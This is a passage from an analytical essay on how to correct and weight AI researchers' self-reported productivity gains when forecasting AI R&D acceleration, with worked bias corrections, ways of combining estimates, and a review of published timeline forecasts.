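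Dividing 3 by 1.5 gives a corrected uplift of 2.0x. The remaining error on a log scale is √(0.35² + 0.6²/349), or about 0.351. Multiplying this by 1.645 for a 90% range and converting back from logarithms gives a factor of 1.78 either way, so the range is about 1.1x to 3.6x.

Uncertainty about the bias accounts for 99% of the variance. If the forecaster knew that the bias was exactly 1.5, the range would shrink to between 1.9x and 2.1x. Halving the uncertainty would narrow the range to between 1.5x and 2.7x. Sample size has much less effect. A survey of only 16 people would give 1.1x to 3.7x, almost the same range as the survey of 349, and a survey of 35,000 wouldn't be noticeably better.

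*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of sources with related errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. In this example, the 349 answers are about as informative as answers from four people with independent errors.

The answer also depends on the best guess for the bias.

| Assumed overestimate | Corrected uplift | 90% range |
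|---|---|---|
| None (factor of 1) | 3.0x | 1.7x to 5.3x |
| Factor of 1.5 | 2.0x | 1.1x to 3.6x |
| Factor of 2 | 1.5x | 0.8x to 2.7x |

These figures all measure speed, so a forecaster interested in value should treat 2.0x as too high or start from METR's value questions.

### Where a correction could come from

The factor of 1.5 is a weak basis for correcting a 2026 survey, because the 16 developers in METR's study used early-2025 tools and estimated time on a fixed list of tasks. METR's later respondents had to assess a whole month of work, much of it done with long-running agents, and to account for tasks they may have taken on only because they had AI.

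The freelancers in the trial by Peng and colleagues probably erred in the opposite direction, reporting only about 0.6 times their measured speed. The two trials' average on a logarithmic scale suggests almost no bias, but their results differ by a factor of 2.5. With only these two trials, a standard deviation of 0.65 would be easier to defend than 0.35. If 1.5 remained the best guess, the range would be 0.7x to 5.8x, and the chance that AI doesn't help at all would rise from about 2% to 14%.

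Dividing the reports by any constant could also be a mistake. If people mostly report a general belief about AI, as they may have in these two trials, their reports contain little information about the true uplift, and the bias varies with that uplift. Turner and colleagues likewise treat biases that change with the size of the effect separately from those that don't.

Other fields have more data for estimating bias. *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021) pools 39 comparisons between an experiment and a non-randomized study of the same question, enough to estimate the average bias and how much it varies. METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that collected survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure.

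*The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (Wu, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) proves that a researcher with one experiment and any number of biased studies should give the biased studies no weight if they consider every size of bias equally likely. The biased studies become useful if the researcher also has calibration studies, which apply the same flawed method where the true effect is known and so reveal how large the method's bias tends to be.

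They demonstrate this with a large randomized experiment in Atlanta, in which a water company sent households a letter comparing their water use with that of other households. They divided the data into 100 parts, kept one as a small experiment and deliberately introduced bias into the rest.

| Evidence | Estimated change in water use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small experiment alone | −1.40 | −4.89 to 2.08 |
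| With biased studies, average bias estimated from the same data | −1.40 | −1.84 to −0.97 |
| With biased studies and calibration studies | −0.58 | −0.90 to −0.27 |
| Full experiment | −0.48 | −0.86 to −0.10 |

The middle rows show a mistake AI forecasters can make. Suppose a survey gives 3x and a trial gives 1.2x, so a forecaster concludes that the survey overstates the gain by a factor of 2.5 and corrects it to 1.2x. The two now agree only because the forecaster used the trial to correct the survey. Counting the corrected survey as extra support for the trial would give false confidence, as it did in the second row. The forecaster has to estimate the survey's bias from evidence other than that trial.

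*RCTs versus Observational Research* criticises an earlier version of the argument for favouring experiments as lopsided, and finds that correcting this brings the result much closer to the views of people who don't automatically prefer experiments. The criticism applies to AI because recent trials also have a bias of unknown size. Many people who expect to gain the most refuse to take part. Forecasters should therefore shift the estimates from trials and widen their uncertainty ranges too.

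### Averages, agreement and expertise

The arithmetic mean is a poor summary of uplift reports. If five people report 1.2x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x and 10x, the arithmetic mean is 3.5x, mostly because of the 10x report. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is 2.6x, and the median is 2x. *The ambiguous role of social influence on the wisdom of crowds* (2020) recommends the geometric mean for quantities that people misjudge by a factor instead of a fixed amount. *Crowd control* finds that the median is generally better because, even after taking logarithms, real answers include more extreme values than a bell curve would produce.

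It is safer to estimate the typical gain from the median and look separately for evidence that a few people have gained far more, because the highest answers are the most likely to contain large upward errors. If the 10x report were true, the arithmetic mean would be the right figure for the team's total output, assuming that its members had been equally productive before.

Francis Galton made averaging famous when he found that the median of 784 farmers' guesses at an ox's weight was more accurate than any individual guess, according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* points out that the usual explanation for such results assumes that individuals are right on average and that their errors are uncorrelated. Developers who use the same products and read the same posts about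 them may meet neither condition.

Agreement can be a warning sign, because people who learn what others think move towards the common answer. If the crowd is biased, the spread then narrows around a wrong value. METR describes Anthropic's survey of 130 staff as a Slack poll. If respondents could see or discuss one another's answers, a narrow spread around 4x would be weaker evidence for that figure than the same spread from people who had answered privately.

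Weighting people by their track record could help, but developers have no track record at estimating their own uplift because they never learn the right answer. Researchers could instead ask developers to predict how long their next ten tasks will take, check the predictions, and give more weight to those who predict well. This would reduce individual error, but good forecasters of task times can still be too optimistic about AI, as developers in METR's 2025 trial were.

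### Adding trials and output data

Once each source has a corrected estimate and an honest range, combining them is straightforward. The forecaster weights each estimate, in logarithms, by one divided by its variance:

log(combined uplift) = Σ wᵢ · log(uplift from source i) / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / varianceᵢ

Suppose that a trial of similar work, corrected for the people who refused to take part, gives 1.4x with a standard deviation of 0.25, for a 90% range of 0.9x to 2.1x. The survey in the worked example gives 2.0x with a standard deviation of 0.35. The trial gets about two thirds of the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.6x, with a range of 1.1x to 2.2x. Including the survey mainly makes it less plausible that AI doesn't help. If the uncertainty about the survey's bias is 0.65 instead of 0.35, the survey gets only an eighth of the weight and the combined estimate is 1.5x.

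The formula assumes that the two sources' errors are unrelated, which is often false. METR's judgement of how much AI had sped up Anthropic drew partly on staff opinions, so combining it with the staff's 4x would count some of those opinions twice. Kwa's estimate from lines of code is a more independent check.

Some output data work better as limits than as estimates. For example, a forecaster can use the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic to rule out most uplifts above 8x.

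*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) lists staff surveys as one of 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. Others cover how researchers divide their time, how many researchers a company employs, how it uses its computing power and what share of its research budget goes on computing. These other measures don't give an uplift directly, but they can contradict a reported one. If staff report 4x while time-tracking software shows that they still spend most of the week on the same manual work as before, the report needs an explanation other than a real 4x uplift.

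### Asking the same people again

Repeated surveys can be informative even if every answer is too high. If the bias is the same in both years, it cancels when the forecaster divides the later figure by the earlier one. For example, if the reported gain rises from 1.3x to 2x, it has grown by a factor of 1.54. If everyone overestimates by a factor of 1.5 in both years, the true figures are 0.87x and 1.33x, and the growth is still 1.54. Surveying the same people both times also removes each person's habit of answering high or low.

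METR's survey has not yet done this, because its figure for March 2025 is only what people remembered a year later. But the median respondent also predicted 2.5x for March 2027, and METR wants to survey the same participants again. If they then report 2x, at least their expectations were too high. If they report 2.5x, their prediction will have matched their later impression, though both could still be wrong.

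The bias may also change, for instance if people come to expect more of their tools, as Chan and colleagues note, or read about METR's 2025 trial and become more cautious. A change of tool can alter it too, because people have to judge different things when an agent works unattended for an hour than when a tool completes a line of code. The answers also need to be numbers, because a worded scale like the one Vella and Blincoe used can hide a large rise.

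### Questions that would produce better evidence

METR makes two main recommendations to AI companies that want to track their own acceleration. The companies should define the quantity carefully, preferably as value instead of speed, and they should ask managers or productivity specialists how much more value employees are producing. A manager who decides what to spend on AI has a practical reason to get the answer right and can compare several people's work. But managers can't observe how the work would have gone without AI either, and they may not see the hours an employee spends correcting an agent.

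METR would also shorten its survey, since many participants complained of fatigue. When it asks what people would give up to keep AI, it would like to ask what their employer would give up, because the employer receives most of the benefit. It also suggests asking the same question about other productivity tools. If people put an equally high price on losing their calendar for a month, their price for AI is weak evidence about AI in particular.

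Chan and colleagues suggest asking separately about each kind of work, such as writing code, designing experiments, reading papers and checking AI output. This would stop people from applying a gain in coding to their whole job. But once AI does a task completely, researchers may no longer think of it as part of their work and leave it out. Using the same list of tasks in every survey would reduce that problem.

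Forecasters would benefit most from learning how large the bias in self-reports is. METR has suggested taking AI away from some respondents for a month. If it chose those respondents at random and measured the output of both groups, it could compare the gains people reported with the actual difference in output. A forecaster would learn more from even a few dozen people in such an experiment than from thousands of additional questionnaires.

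### How published forecasts have used uplift

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a reported uplift as an upper limit. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself, without any growth in staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of AI capability × points of capability per unit of better methods > 1

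They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which, like Anthropic's own index, combines many benchmarks. From published data, they estimate that the first quantity is about 1 and the third about 6.5. The second must then exceed 1/6.5, so each additional point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

To see how close AI is to that threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that the older model gave no uplift and that the newer generation gives the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely too high, so the true figure should be even further below the threshold.

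This is a good use of a biased number because the conclusion holds however large the bias is, as long as people aren't underestimating. An average uplift of about 9x would have been needed to reach 15% per point. But the average gain per point could hide a recent acceleration. If uplift had risen from 1x to 2x over the first 12 points and from 2x to 4x over the last four, the latest gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to be rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

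The AI Futures Project relies more heavily on the reports. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest model assumes the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles at regular intervals until uplift reaches a level that corresponds to full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts uplift at 2x now and 20x at full automation, with the gain doubling every five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

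| Uplift now | Months to 20x if the gain doubles every 5 months | Months to 20x if it doubles every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 30 | 21 |
| 2x | 21 | 15 |
| 4x | 13 | 9 |

Kokotajlo arrived at 2x by informally combining several sources. He treats 1.04x, from METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound, and also considers Anthropic's 4x and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x. The geometric mean of those three figures happens to be 1.9x.

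His estimate of the doubling time starts from two Anthropic surveys, which gave 1.25x and, seven months later, 4x. The gain over 1x rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. He lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually good for its date, and then to five because colleagues he respects think growth has been slower. He acknowledges that staff probably overestimate their gains, but argues that the trend holds unless that bias has been growing.

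That argument works only for one kind of bias. If staff always report twice their true gain, the true gain rose from 0.125 to 1.5, and the doubling time is unchanged. But if they always overstate the whole multiplier by a factor of 1.2, the true uplift rose from 1.04x to 3.33x, and the gain doubled every 1.2 months. With a factor of 1.5, AI would have been slowing people down at the time of the first survey, and the doubling time couldn't be calculated. When the first gain is close to zero, a small error in it has a huge effect on the trend.

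The two surveys also covered different people. The 1.25x figure was the median for 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, while the 4x figure came from staff across research teams. If a forecaster started instead from the 1.5x average that a larger group of Anthropic staff reported in August 2025, the doubling time would be 2.7 months.

The AI Futures Project gets similar dates from two other methods, which extrapolate the length of tasks that AI can complete and the revenue of AI companies, and finds this somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods and recognise that they could have favoured values that fit their existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent teams. A reader of the forecast raised a more basic objection, that even a huge speedup for human programmers doesn't show that AI can work without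 them.

Uplift assumptions can move these forecasts by years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before that point.

Forecasters can also skip uplift and predict the acceleration directly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute that surveyed 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). They estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. The measure of progress combined larger training runs with better methods.

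| Condition | Specialists' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI outperforms human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

The imagined test result removed most of the disagreement, but an imagined expert consensus that AI could replace human researchers did not. The specialists thought such a consensus would make the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. People therefore disagree about how much weight to give expert opinion, and self-reported uplift is a similar kind of evidence.

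The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the 20%, 8% and 18% figures to show how uncertain AI's effect on AI research is. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was tiny.

Averaging the log odds of the first two probabilities gives about 13%. Forecasting researchers often then move such an average further from the middle, which they call extremizing. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with two experts who each put the chance of an event at two thirds. The combined answer should stay at two thirds if they have seen the same evidence, but if each has seen something different, their evidence adds up, and in the book's example the answer is three quarters. According to *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), the more information forecasters share, the less extremizing is appropriate, and sometimes the average should move back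 towards the middle.

The same reasoning applies to estimates of quantities. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) notes that forecasts from close colleagues need little extremizing. AI forecasters mostly know the same few METR trials and Anthropic surveys, so if a group of them all estimate 2x, their agreement is no reason to raise the combined estimate above that.

### Whether self-reports deserve any weight

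The argument for ignoring self-reports rests on the theorem by Wu and colleagues, which implies that a forecaster who knows nothing about the reports' bias should give them no weight. Forecasters can learn almost nothing about that bias from two conflicting trials with old tools. A precise-looking median from hundreds of people may do more harm than good, because it is hard to forget. Even with a perfect average of personal gains, METR doesn't know how to convert it into the speed of AI progress as a whole.

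But forecasters do know something about the bias. If the typical gain were 10x, METR's median respondent, who reported 3x, would be underestimating by a factor of more than 3. Among groups with both self-reported and measured gains, the freelancers in the trial by Peng and colleagues underestimated the most, and they were off by a factor of only about 1.7. The median of 3x is therefore good evidence against a typical gain of 10x. It is weaker evidence against no gain, which would require people to overestimate by a factor of 3, twice the factor in METR's 2025 trial.

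Self-reports are also among the few sources that keep up with the tools, because a company can survey its staff within days of giving them a new model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that productivity studies have mostly tested tools well behind the best available. Trials become more expensive as AI improves, because doing tasks without AI takes comparatively longer.

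The case for using self-reports is stronger than the case for discarding them, as long as forecasters weight them according to what is known about their bias. A well-designed trial or output measure should usually count for more than a survey when estimating current uplift. Self-reports are more useful for setting an upper limit on uplift and for detecting change between two surveys of the same people. A forecaster who leaves them out still needs an estimate for tools that no trial has covered, and will probably base it on personal experience with AI, which is a self-report from one person.
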